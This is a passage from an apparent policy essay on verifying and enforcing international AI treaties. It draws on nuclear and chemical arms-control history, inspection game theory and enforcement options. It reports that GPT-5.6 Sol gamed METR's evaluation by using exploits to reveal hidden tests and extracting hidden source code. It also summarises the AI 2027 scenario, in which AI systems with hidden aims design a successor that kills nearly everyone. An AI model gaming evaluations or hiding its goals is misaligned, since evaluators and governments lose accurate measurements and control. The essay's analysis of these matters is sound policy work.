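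False alarms can also weaken deterrence if they seriously harm honest states. If other governments treat an unconfirmed alarm almost as harshly as a proven violation, F rises and states gain less from being honest. The parties therefore have good reason to limit the harm from false alarms by resolving them quickly and privately.

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) finds that if the inspector can change its threshold later, there is no stable outcome in which the inspected party always complies. If that party always complied, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would do better to stop raising alarms, and the party would then gain by cheating. *Inspector Leadership* (1996) examines a remedy in which the inspector credibly announces its strategy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that an inspector that can commit in this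 way keeps the other party compliant for as long as inspections remain.

AI inspectors could be cheap enough to run without a yearly quota, so a state could not wait until the year's inspections were used up and then cheat. The parties could also record the alarm threshold together with the hash of the model, so that neither government could quietly change the threshold during a crisis. But software can't commit governments to act on the alarms they receive.

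### The Novaya Zemlya false alarm

On August 16, 1997, instruments recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier. According to Richards and Kim (1997), a prototype international data center in Virginia automatically located the tremor about an hour later. It had occurred under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometers from the test site. Norwegian seismologists also quickly placed it at least that far away (Ringdal et al., 1997).

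CIA analysts nevertheless first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. The Washington Times reported the suspicion in late August. A US statement quoted by the Arms Control Association referred to "a seismic event with explosive characteristics" but said officials had reached no conclusion. Russia denied testing a weapon and demanded an apology. Nilsen (1997) reported that by mid-September a classified Air Force study had found that the tremor was most likely a small earthquake. Other officials were still calling the cause unresolved later that month.

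On November 4, eleven weeks after the tremor, the CIA announced that an independent panel had concluded it was almost certainly not nuclear. The panel also said experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion, but many seismologists disagreed. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) quotes Lynn Sykes of Columbia University as saying that experts in four countries had reached a strong consensus that it was a small earthquake.

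Some of the confusion was bad luck, as the closest station in the treaty's network was out of service that day. The panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had been conducting weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August, so two unrelated events seemed to confirm each other. Politics probably made the mistake harder to correct. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* reports that some officials and scientists partly blamed the CIA's and senior policymakers' reluctance to admit an error. The Russian foreign ministry suggested a connection with the US Senate's debate on ratifying the treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*.

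Scientists outside government could check the accusation because more than 10,000 seismographic stations around the world record tremors for research. Richards and Kim used records from one in northern Finland that had also recorded a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The 1997 tremor produced a different pattern of waves from the test, typical of an earthquake, and a smaller tremor followed nearby about four hours later.

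The International Data Centre for the nuclear test ban treaty sends its data to governments, which decide for themselves whether a tremor was a nuclear test. A sealed AI inspector would give governments only its conclusion and withhold the data. If it made a mistake while inspecting an AI data center, outside scientists would have nothing to examine.

More sensitive instruments don't necessarily reduce such mistakes. Sykes (1997), in *Anatomy of a False Alarm*, links the episode to better seismic arrays, which detect more small earthquakes near test sites and so give analysts more events to misidentify. An AI inspector that reads every file in a laboratory will likewise find many more strange but lawful programs than a person who reads a few hundred.

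### When the facts are clear and the rule is not

Better data could settle the dispute over Novaya Zemlya because it was about what had happened. In other disputes, governments may agree on what happened but disagree about whether the rule forbids it.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this could happen under a cap on capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task, it included exploits in its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

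METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted each cheating attempt as a failure, its usual practice. The estimate rose to 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

Suppose a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's usual scoring but illegal under the other two methods. Two governments could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about which method the treaty required. One could argue that the model didn't do the work and should get no credit. The other could reply that the cap should forbid systems that can break into their own tests.

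METR's 11.3-hour estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so even governments that agreed on the scoring could not be sure the model was below 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or longer. Adding more long tasks would narrow the range, but governments would still have to agree on how to score a cheating attempt.

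METR also considered results on other tests that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This approach seems reasonable, but governments that distrust each other would find it hard to write into a treaty.

Governments could agree on a scoring method before anyone runs the test, and could prefer limits that need less interpretation. A compute cap is clearer than a capability cap, but Daley lists several questions that governments would still have to answer. These include how to add up the compute used in a run that spans several sites, and how to decide when better algorithms have made the limit obsolete.

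If the treaty doesn't settle such a question, an AI inspector that answers "complied" or "did not comply" is interpreting the treaty as well as reporting a fact. Whoever trained it would have influenced that interpretation, perhaps without knowing it. The parties could reduce this problem by allowing a fourth answer, "the rule does not settle this case", after which governments would have to decide what the rule means. Allowing this answer would reveal almost nothing more about the host's secrets.

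### How much uncertainty is acceptable

No verification system catches all cheating, so someone has to decide how much it may miss. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which she argues that governments make this decision politically. The detection limits and measurable error rates of instruments do not determine how much of the remaining risk a country should accept. Gallagher also concludes that the end of the Cold War did not settle basic questions about how much verification is appropriate.

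The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree in 1963 on whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, which supports her view. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States had suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union had offered three. Soviet negotiators withdrew that offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send spies. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own administration was divided over how many were necessary.

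If there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose at random which to investigate, three inspections would give them a 3 percent chance of investigating any particular tremor, and seven would give them a 7 percent chance. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, but the calculation doesn't suggest that seven inspections were safe and three were useless.

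Technology did influence the dispute. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* recalled the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, saying that advances in detection might make international control stations unnecessary. The administration quickly said this was not its policy. From 1960 to 1963 the gap between the two sides' numbers fell from 17 to about four, but they still could not agree. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes how negotiators reached agreement after only 12 days of talks in Moscow once they had set underground tests aside.

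Opponents of a treaty can also exploit real uncertainty. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state hides a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity that muffles the shock. The method was real, but Richards and Kim estimate that the cavity would need to be larger than 100,000 cubic meters and that the explosion would still produce signals that could justify an inspection. Opponents of limits on AI could similarly point to training spread over 100 small hidden sites. Such training might be possible, and they could present it as proof that nobody can verify a compute cap, even if hiding the training this way would be difficult or risky in practice.

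American officials have tried to define an acceptable level of uncertainty. In the 1980s, the arms negotiator Paul Nitze defined verification as effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added a requirement to detect patterns of smaller violations, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* notes that the standard doesn't require certainty but leaves little room for error when the goal is to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

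A book on verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also argues against treating every possible violation as equally important. Governments would still have to decide which AI violations are significant, and this would depend on whether they mainly feared dangerous models or falling behind rivals.

The Alva Myrdal Centre's scoring of past treaties gives Gallagher some quantitative support. High-risk treaties score about 14 points higher on verification intensity than low-risk ones, so risk does matter. But the Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.8, while the Open Skies treaty scores 36.5, above the high-risk average. The Centre thinks politics explains such outliers better than risk does. Its scores depend on its choices about what to count, so they are only suggestive.

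### Who settles a dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first nuclear arms agreements. It met in private and could act only when both sides agreed. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that it believed violated the treaty limiting missile defenses. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space and didn't admit the violation until 1989. A private commission can work well for honest misunderstandings, because neither government has to back down in public, but it works badly if one side is lying and loses little by delaying.

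At the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report suspected violations to the director general, who passes the reports to a board of 35 governments. The board decides by vote, so the accused state can't block a finding. But these governments have their own allies and interests. In 2003, inspectors reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions.

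The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The treaty's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors must get access to the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country. The host may protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, which at a data center would hide most of what inspectors came to see.

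No state had requested such an inspection by 2025. A government that requests one and finds nothing embarrasses itself and reveals something about its intelligence sources to the other side. The right to inspect may still deter cheating, but the procedure is untested in a serious dispute.

| Procedure | Who can raise a case | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral commission | Either party | Both parties together | The accused can block a finding |
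| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspectors, through the director general | A board of 35 governments | Slow, and open to political voting |
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Any member state | The executive council, after inspectors report | No state had used it by 2025 |
| Test-ban monitoring | Any government that receives the data | Each government for itself | Governments can reach different conclusions |

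The International Court of Justice would be less political than the UN Security Council, and the physicist Zia Mian has suggested that it should judge such disputes instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) calls the idea interesting but doubts that the court could act quickly or effectively enough. The court's cases often take years, and a developer could train several generations of AI models in that time. A court would be more useful for settling what an unclear rule means before anyone has broken it.

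A bilateral commission would probably be the easiest option for the US and China to negotiate, and it would suit disputes over what a rule means. Factual disputes need a faster procedure that the accused can't block. For example, the two governments could agree that an alarm automatically triggers a second check within a few days, before the commission discusses the case.

### What an AI verdict would change

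An AI inspector can judge the same case again with no memory of its first answer, which a person cannot do. If the parties keep the model, the original records and the exact software settings, an appeal body can rerun the inspection. It can also change details that should not matter, such as file names or the order in which the model reads the files. If the verdict then changes, the original verdict was probably unreliable.

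Rerunning the model would normally repeat any mistake it had made, so the appeal body also needs a different method, such as having human experts review the case or repeating part of the original training.

Before relying on the inspector, the parties could measure its false-alarm rate by testing it on lawful cases as well as planted violations. However, they would need realistic examples of lawful work, and laboratories are reluctant to share their most unusual research. Without those examples, the inspector might raise false alarms on new methods more often than it did in testing.

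Explaining a verdict without revealing secrets is harder than giving the verdict alone. A verdict of "did not comply" gives an honest host nothing to rebut and other governments little reason to believe it. As a compromise, the parties could agree beforehand on a list of 1,000 possible reasons, from which the inspector would choose one. For example, it might report that the second job on a cluster began with the weights from the first. This choice would reveal at most 10 bits beyond the verdict, while a page of 3,000 ordinary characters could carry up to 24,000.

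Even a well-chosen reason is a claim without evidence. The host could release its records to prove its innocence, but an honest host might then have to either give away valuable research or remain under suspicion. Daley suggests that a panel with security clearance, or one that both sides trust, could do the most sensitive testing of a verification system and publish its conclusions and margins of error but not its methods. A similar panel could review disputed alarms by reading the records in the sealed room. That would bring back human inspectors, but only for the few alarms that a second check had confirmed.

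METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how confidentiality can affect even a friendly inspection. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information, and its communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR says it understood this review to cover only confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and says the public should not regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a state could veto an AI inspector's reasons in the same way, it could keep other governments from learning why it had failed an inspection.

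Secrecy also makes public debate harder. *Politics of verification* describes supporters of arms control who exaggerated what satellites could see and opponents who produced long lists of alleged Soviet violations. Nearly all the relevant information was secret, so the public could not easily judge who was right. The public would know even less about a sealed AI inspector unless the parties published its test results and error rates.

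An appeal also has to be quick. The American investigation of Novaya Zemlya took eleven weeks, but the disguised training run in the earlier example would finish 32 days after passing the cap. One solution is to suspend the suspicious job during the second check. If each of the 12 false alarms a year stopped one site for five days, the total loss would be 60 site-days out of 365,000, or less than 0.02 percent. The parties could then set a sensitive threshold, because an honest state would lose little from a false alarm.

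A government planning to cheat could abuse this procedure by filling its sites with unusual but lawful programs, so that the inspector raised dozens of false alarms and other governments stopped taking the inspector seriously. To discourage this, the parties could require operators to register unusual programs beforehand and treat repeated failure to register them as a breach.

### Who decides what to forbid and when a pause ends

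The most difficult disputes may arise without any suspected violation, for example over whether a pause should end. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces questions for supporters of a pause from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the Trump White House. He asks what specific condition would have to be met for an American–Chinese pause to end, who would decide whether it had been met, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed.

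An AI inspector could check a precise condition, such as whether a model had passed certain safety tests, but two governments would still have to agree on which tests should be enough. They would have even more to argue about if the condition were something like broad scientific consensus.

Much depends on what happens if the two governments disagree about ending the pause. Cautious governments would prefer that it continue until both agree to end it. Either could then prolong it indefinitely, and a country that benefits from the delay has an incentive to say that the work is still unsafe. Governments worried about being trapped would prefer that the pause end on a fixed date unless both renew it, which would let either end it by refusing. Plan A leans toward requiring both to agree before the pause ends, since the two countries raise the ceiling on capabilities together.

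Ball also asks whether a pause would require capital controls, to stop American investors from funding chip factories and laboratories in other countries, and whether governments would have to revoke researchers' passports. He notes that autocratic regimes commonly use such measures, and asks whether every country able to host large data centers would have to join the pause instead. Controlling the supply of chips might make the harshest measures unnecessary, because researchers who emigrate can't train frontier models without chips. That argument weakens if other countries learn to make the chips, or if small experiments abroad produce much better algorithms.

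*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal. It argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and how each could destroy the other's, but includes almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system acquire new skills while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

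The essay objects that agreements are supposed to make such contests of strength less necessary, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as an example. It argues that the omission is probably not accidental, because any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

A member of the AI Futures Project replies that the group debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The member thinks that research transparency combined with the mutual ability to destroy compute would significantly improve on the present situation, even if countries had to handle disputes case by case.

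The World Trade Organization's history gives this reply some support. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. So a detailed procedure doesn't bind a powerful country that no longer wants it. But the system settled many disputes before then, so its failure doesn't show that procedures are useless.

The critic answers that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign, because they would be giving a rival the power to cripple their economies without knowing how the two sides would settle a disagreement. The critic also argues that nuclear deterrence is easier to manage because radar can detect a missile launch, while the sign of a dangerous AI project might be that a panel of experts had agreed after a long dispute. An AI inspector with a measured error rate could provide a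 clearer signal of some violations, such as an oversized training run. It would be much less useful for a new method like continual learning, where governments could know exactly what a company had done and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

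## What follows when a violation is proven

Governments can agree that a state has broken a treaty and still do nothing about it. In 1936, Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which its treaties required it to keep demilitarized. All of Europe could see the violation, but as Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up* notes, neither Britain nor France nor any other treaty party took enforcement action.

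The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, studied what follows a detected violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and "After Detection—What?" (1961). He argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that detection won't deter a state "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

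Iklé doubted that the usual reactions to a violation would be enough to deter cheating. The world soon forgets a violation. Sanctions work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured state may not want to endanger its other policies by imposing them. It can also rearm until the military balance is what it would have been without the treaty, but then a violator gains if it isn't caught and loses little if it is. Iklé thought that effective deterrence required a punishment that went further, such as a larger military build-up, which would require the injured state to accept higher defense spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

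### How likely a response has to be

The inequality from the optimist's argument shows how much depends on the response. A violator suffers the penalty L if others both detect the violation in time (probability *p*) and respond (probability *r*), and otherwise keeps the gain G, so cheating is unattractive when

p × r × L > (1 − p × r) × G

This restates the earlier condition. The table shows what it implies if the gain and the loss are equal. The last column gives the smallest penalty that would deter the state if they are unequal.

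| Chance of detection | Chance of response | Chance of punishment | Does cheating pay? | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 27% | Yes | 2.7 |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | Yes | 2.3 |
| 90% | 60% | 54% | No | 0.85 |

Perfect detection makes almost no difference in the second row because the chance of punishment cannot exceed the chance that governments respond. In the third row, detection is no better than in the first, but governments respond twice as often, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. Better detection cannot compensate if governments are expected to ignore seven out of ten proven violations.

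The formula treats *r* as a fixed number, but a government weighs its own costs when deciding whether to respond, and a violator can raise those costs with threats. The formula also assumes that a punished state loses what it gained by cheating, which may be false once a model exists.

G depends on beliefs too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, even if cheating were never punished. The formula also treats a state as a single decision-maker weighing possible gains and losses, which some scholars of international law think is the wrong way to understand most treaties.

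### Whether states comply without punishment

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. Once a government has adopted a treaty, its departments follow the rules by routine, and an official who wants to break them openly has to overcome strong resistance. Many violations are unintentional and may come from unclear rules or a government's inability to carry them out. Chayes and Chayes think sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful use, so they favor consultation, practical help and transparency. They compare treaties to highway speed limits, where the police tolerate some speeding but try to keep it within bounds.

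This managerial view would make AI inspectors more valuable. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery lowers the benefits a deliberate violator can expect, and so deters "regardless of the prospect of sanctions" (quoted in Downs et al.). For example, a secret lead in AI may be worth much less if rivals learn of it early and work harder to catch up.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states usually comply with treaties, but argues that this is because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them, so they have little to gain by cheating. An orchestra that cuts its rehearsals can similarly make few mistakes if it chooses easier music. For example, the SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both had already planned.

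Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model of two countries that cut tariffs, a 5 percent cut holds if the victim of cheating retaliates for two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. More generally, as a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation, so the punishment has to grow too.

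World trade offers some evidence for this. Under the original trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorized retaliation only once. When they agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Arms control is a less clear example. The INF and START treaties required deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, but Downs and colleagues suspect that political changes in Moscow had already made those cuts less of a sacrifice.

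Both schools may be right about different limits on AI. A duty to announce large training runs would require little of a state, and many breaches would probably be honest mistakes about which jobs to count. Governments could resolve most of these through talks. A long pause would be among the deepest agreements states have ever made, since they would give up revenue and perhaps a decisive lead. Chayes and Chayes themselves accept that one egregious violation by a major power can make a treaty collapse. Downs and colleagues' argument for enforcement is therefore more convincing for a pause.

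### Violations that met a weak response

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues report that the United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and that Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent heavier than announced. Although spies could watch the ships under construction, American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged an effective response to those they knew about or suspected.

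Syria's use of chemical weapons shows that a formal response can be slow even after investigators reach a clear finding. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. According to SpaceWar, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in 2017.

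In April 2021, four years after the chemical attacks that prompted the vote, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that the organization had never before suspended a member's rights, but *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (DW, 2021) calls the motion "largely symbolic".

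Individual governments acted faster. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after another sarin attack in April 2017. The strike was quick and credible, but it did not end Syria's use of chemical weapons. A year later, after an attack in the town of Douma, the United States struck again with Britain and France.

The response to Russia's violation of the INF Treaty ended the treaty. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), regular inspections stopped in 2001, ten years after the two sides eliminated their missiles, and American officials learned of the Russian violation only after 2010. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied.

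Experts disagreed about how to respond to Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued against retaliating by leaving the treaty or other arms-control agreements. War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* criticized those who wanted only to coax Russia back into compliance. The United States withdrew in August 2019, which freed it to build the missiles the treaty had banned but also freed Russia from the ban. This was close to Iklé's prediction that a state caught violating a treaty would end up no worse off than if there had been no treaty.

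Neither case looks like a misunderstanding that better consultation could have resolved, but firm enforcement was not possible either. Russia could veto Security Council action against Syria, and nobody could force Russia to give up a missile.

Pressure has worked when the responding state had strong leverage over the violator. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American military protection, abandon plans in the 1970s for plants that could have extracted plutonium. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is a harder case because the United States had no such leverage over Moscow. The United States stayed in the missile-defense treaty but made progress on later agreements depend on resolving the radar dispute, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle the radar. But this took years, and the unfinished radar posed little danger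 in the meantime.

The United States and China together would have that leverage over most other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that a coalition led by the two could bring in other potential AI developers or suppress their work, with sanctions if necessary. That is plausible as long as both agree on who has violated the limit, but it gives little indication of what either could do if the other violated it.

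### What states could do to an AI violator

Governments have no experience with most of the responses proposed for AI, so the ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Response | Speed | Credibility | Danger of escalation | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and chip sanctions | Months to years | High against small states, lower between the US and China | Low at first | The violator already has the chips it needs |
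| Sabotage | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Moderate | High if the victim can see who did it | Attackers must know where the project is |
| Protective actions under MIRI's draft treaty | Days to weeks | Moderate against third countries, low between the US and China | High | A violator will not respect a ban on retaliation |
| Data centers held as hostages | Hours to days | Fairly high | High in a false alarm | Hidden chips are not hostages |
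| Chips that need a renewed license | Days | High if the lock works | Moderate | A rival could withhold the license for other reasons |
| An AI that enforces the treaty | Seconds to hours | Very high if the AI works as intended | Unknown | Nobody may be able to overrule it |

**Sanctions** are the least dangerous response and usually the slowest. Stopping new chip deliveries would not interrupt the run in the earlier example, because the state already has 50,000 chips when the run passes the cap on day 58. Chip sanctions would mainly make later violations harder, since few companies make the chips.

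A penalty also has to take away something the violator still has. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to restrict it again adds little to L. The United States could create a stronger threat by selling China more chips under an agreement and making further sales depend on compliance.

Existing controls give some reason for caution about what chip sanctions can achieve. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that nuclear arms control offers a good model for rules on AI but not for enforcing them. It points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone. The controls did not stop China, but they may still have harmed it, and deterrence depends on that harm.

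**Sabotage** could stop a violation as well as punish it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that major powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it gain lasting dominance. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists without any treaty.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that begins with spying. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's weights so that training quietly goes wrong, and then open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. After those come physical attacks on data centers, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and then broader hostilities. A state could try to protect its data center by building it underground, but the paper estimates that construction would take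 three to five times as long, giving rivals more time to interfere.

Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so a state that quietly sabotages one is more likely to avoid blame. But this ambiguity also weakens deterrence, because a victim that blames bad luck will start again, and other states will learn nothing about the consequences of cheating. An open attack shows everyone the consequences, but it puts the victim, which may have nuclear weapons, under pressure to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce this risk by having states explain the escalation ladder in advance and build data centers far from cities.

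They also give AI inspectors a role. An inspector that protected secrets could show which data centers only served customers, so rivals would have no reason to attack them. This would make sabotage more precise and give states a reason to admit the inspector. But attacks can also end cooperation with inspectors, as in Iran in 2025, and an attack that destroys only part of a project may leave other states knowing much less about what remains.

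The MIRI draft treaty is meant to turn such attacks into a legal procedure. Under the draft, a state would have five days to answer an inquiry about its compliance. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. But the council would act only by unanimous consent, so either country could block a decision against itself.

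The draft therefore also lets a state act alone. *Article XII*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book on superintelligence, allows "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a state must try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. It must also publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat such an action as a provocation, and the council reviews it afterward.

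The public statement is a good idea because it would help other governments tell a limited strike from the start of a war. The promise not to retaliate is much less convincing. A state that has already broken the treaty to build superintelligence would hardly feel bound by it while a rival was destroying its data centers. The promise might still influence countries outside the conflict that have to decide which side to support.

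**Hostage data centers** would let countries prepare the penalty in advance. Under Plan A, each country could disable or seize the other's new data centers, some of them in third countries. This threat would be more believable than a promise to send bombers across an ocean, and it would make L large for a state that relied heavily on those sites. A state that planned to cheat might first move chips out of reach, which would warn its rivals. However, both governments would know that carrying out the threat once would use up much of their future influence, and neither could disable or seize a cluster it had not found.

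**Licensed chips** would stop working unless the other party renewed their permission to run. If licenses lasted a week, the 50,000 chips could do at most another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations after a refusal, or 12 percent of the cap. Almost every other response requires a government to act, but the violator's licensed chips would stop even if the other government couldn't decide what to do, because they need its signature to keep running.

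This advantage also makes licenses hard to accept, because either government could let them lapse during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. The parties could agree that licenses renew automatically unless a second check has confirmed a violation, but then someone would have to make the decision after all. Existing chips also have no such lock, and a state that owns chips with one would have years to try to break it. *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It has a simpler rule. Operators must switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. This rule needs no special chip, but a government could refuse to carry it out.

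**An AI that enforces the treaty** would combine inspection and punishment in one system. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor to keep the peace between the two countries. Such a system could respond in seconds, without a government's worries about the next election. In the scenario's darker ending, however, the systems that design it have aims their governments don't know about, and the successor eventually kills nearly everyone. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it illustrates the problem. Governments can ignore a sealed inspector's finding of a violation, but to make automatic enforcement reliable, they would have to give up much of their power to stop it.

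### Why a late finding is worth little

According to Chayes and Chayes, Carter administration officials wanted enough warning to respond effectively to significant cheating, even before Paul Nitze made timely detection his standard in the 1980s. With missiles, years might pass between the first test and a force large enough to matter. In the example of the 50,000-chip data center, the other parties have only 32 days after the breach to respond. The OPCW took four years to penalize Syria, and the United States left the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia.

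Stopping the run within those 32 days would still leave the state with a usable model, because developers save snapshots during training. By day 58 it has one at the cap, and if the other parties stop the run on day 70, it keeps one that took 21 percent more operations than the cap allows. The state can also copy any snapshot quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Once a copy is stored elsewhere, destroying the data center no longer removes the model.

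A violator that has copied the weights can be punished and still keep its gain. The condition for deterrence then becomes

p × r × L > G

Here *p* includes late findings. If the gain and the loss are equal, this condition cannot hold, even if detection and punishment are certain. With a 90 percent chance of detection and a 60 percent chance of a response, the penalty has to be about 1.9 times the gain, whereas 0.85 times was enough when punishment also took the gain away. A penalty that large is hard to imagine for a state that hopes for a permanent advantage.

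A late finding still has some uses. Other states can drop their own limits and try to catch up, or improve their defenses against what the new model can do. Running millions of copies also takes many chips, so licenses could limit how much the violator benefits. These measures help if the main fear is falling behind. They would do much less about a model that could run on a few chips and help a small group design a biological weapon, or about one that had escaped its developers' control.

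The parties could instead respond to earlier signs. MIRI's draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP but requires monitoring from a hundredth of that level. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each monitored run on site, and the treaty's technical body can pause a run it finds alarming. Under the same ratio, the example's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would mean that a run needs approval from 10²⁴ FLOP onward, which the site would reach in about 14 hours. An operator without approval would be in breach more than 57 days before it passed the cap.

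Early thresholds give governments time to act before anyone builds a dangerous system. They also reduce the need for punishment, because on-site inspectors can refuse to approve a training run before it starts. But early thresholds catch many more harmless runs, and governments may be reluctant to respond strongly when nobody has yet built anything dangerous. Early thresholds also work only at sites that inspectors know about.

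### Whether better evidence would lead to a response

An AI inspector might make a response more likely by producing evidence that other states believe. According to Roberts, American accusations have often failed to persuade. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but could not build support for the claim. Many American allies concluded that they could not rely on American evidence. In 1998, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to convince critics that the plant had made weapons.

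Governments also often keep their best evidence secret to protect spies and satellites. An AI inspector would work from the host's own records, and hashes would reveal any later changes to them. Its report could therefore go to every party without exposing any intelligence source. Governments that doubted the report could have the inspection repeated with their own experts watching, if the host still allowed it. The report should go out immediately, because a host that learns of an adverse finding may refuse access before anyone can check it.

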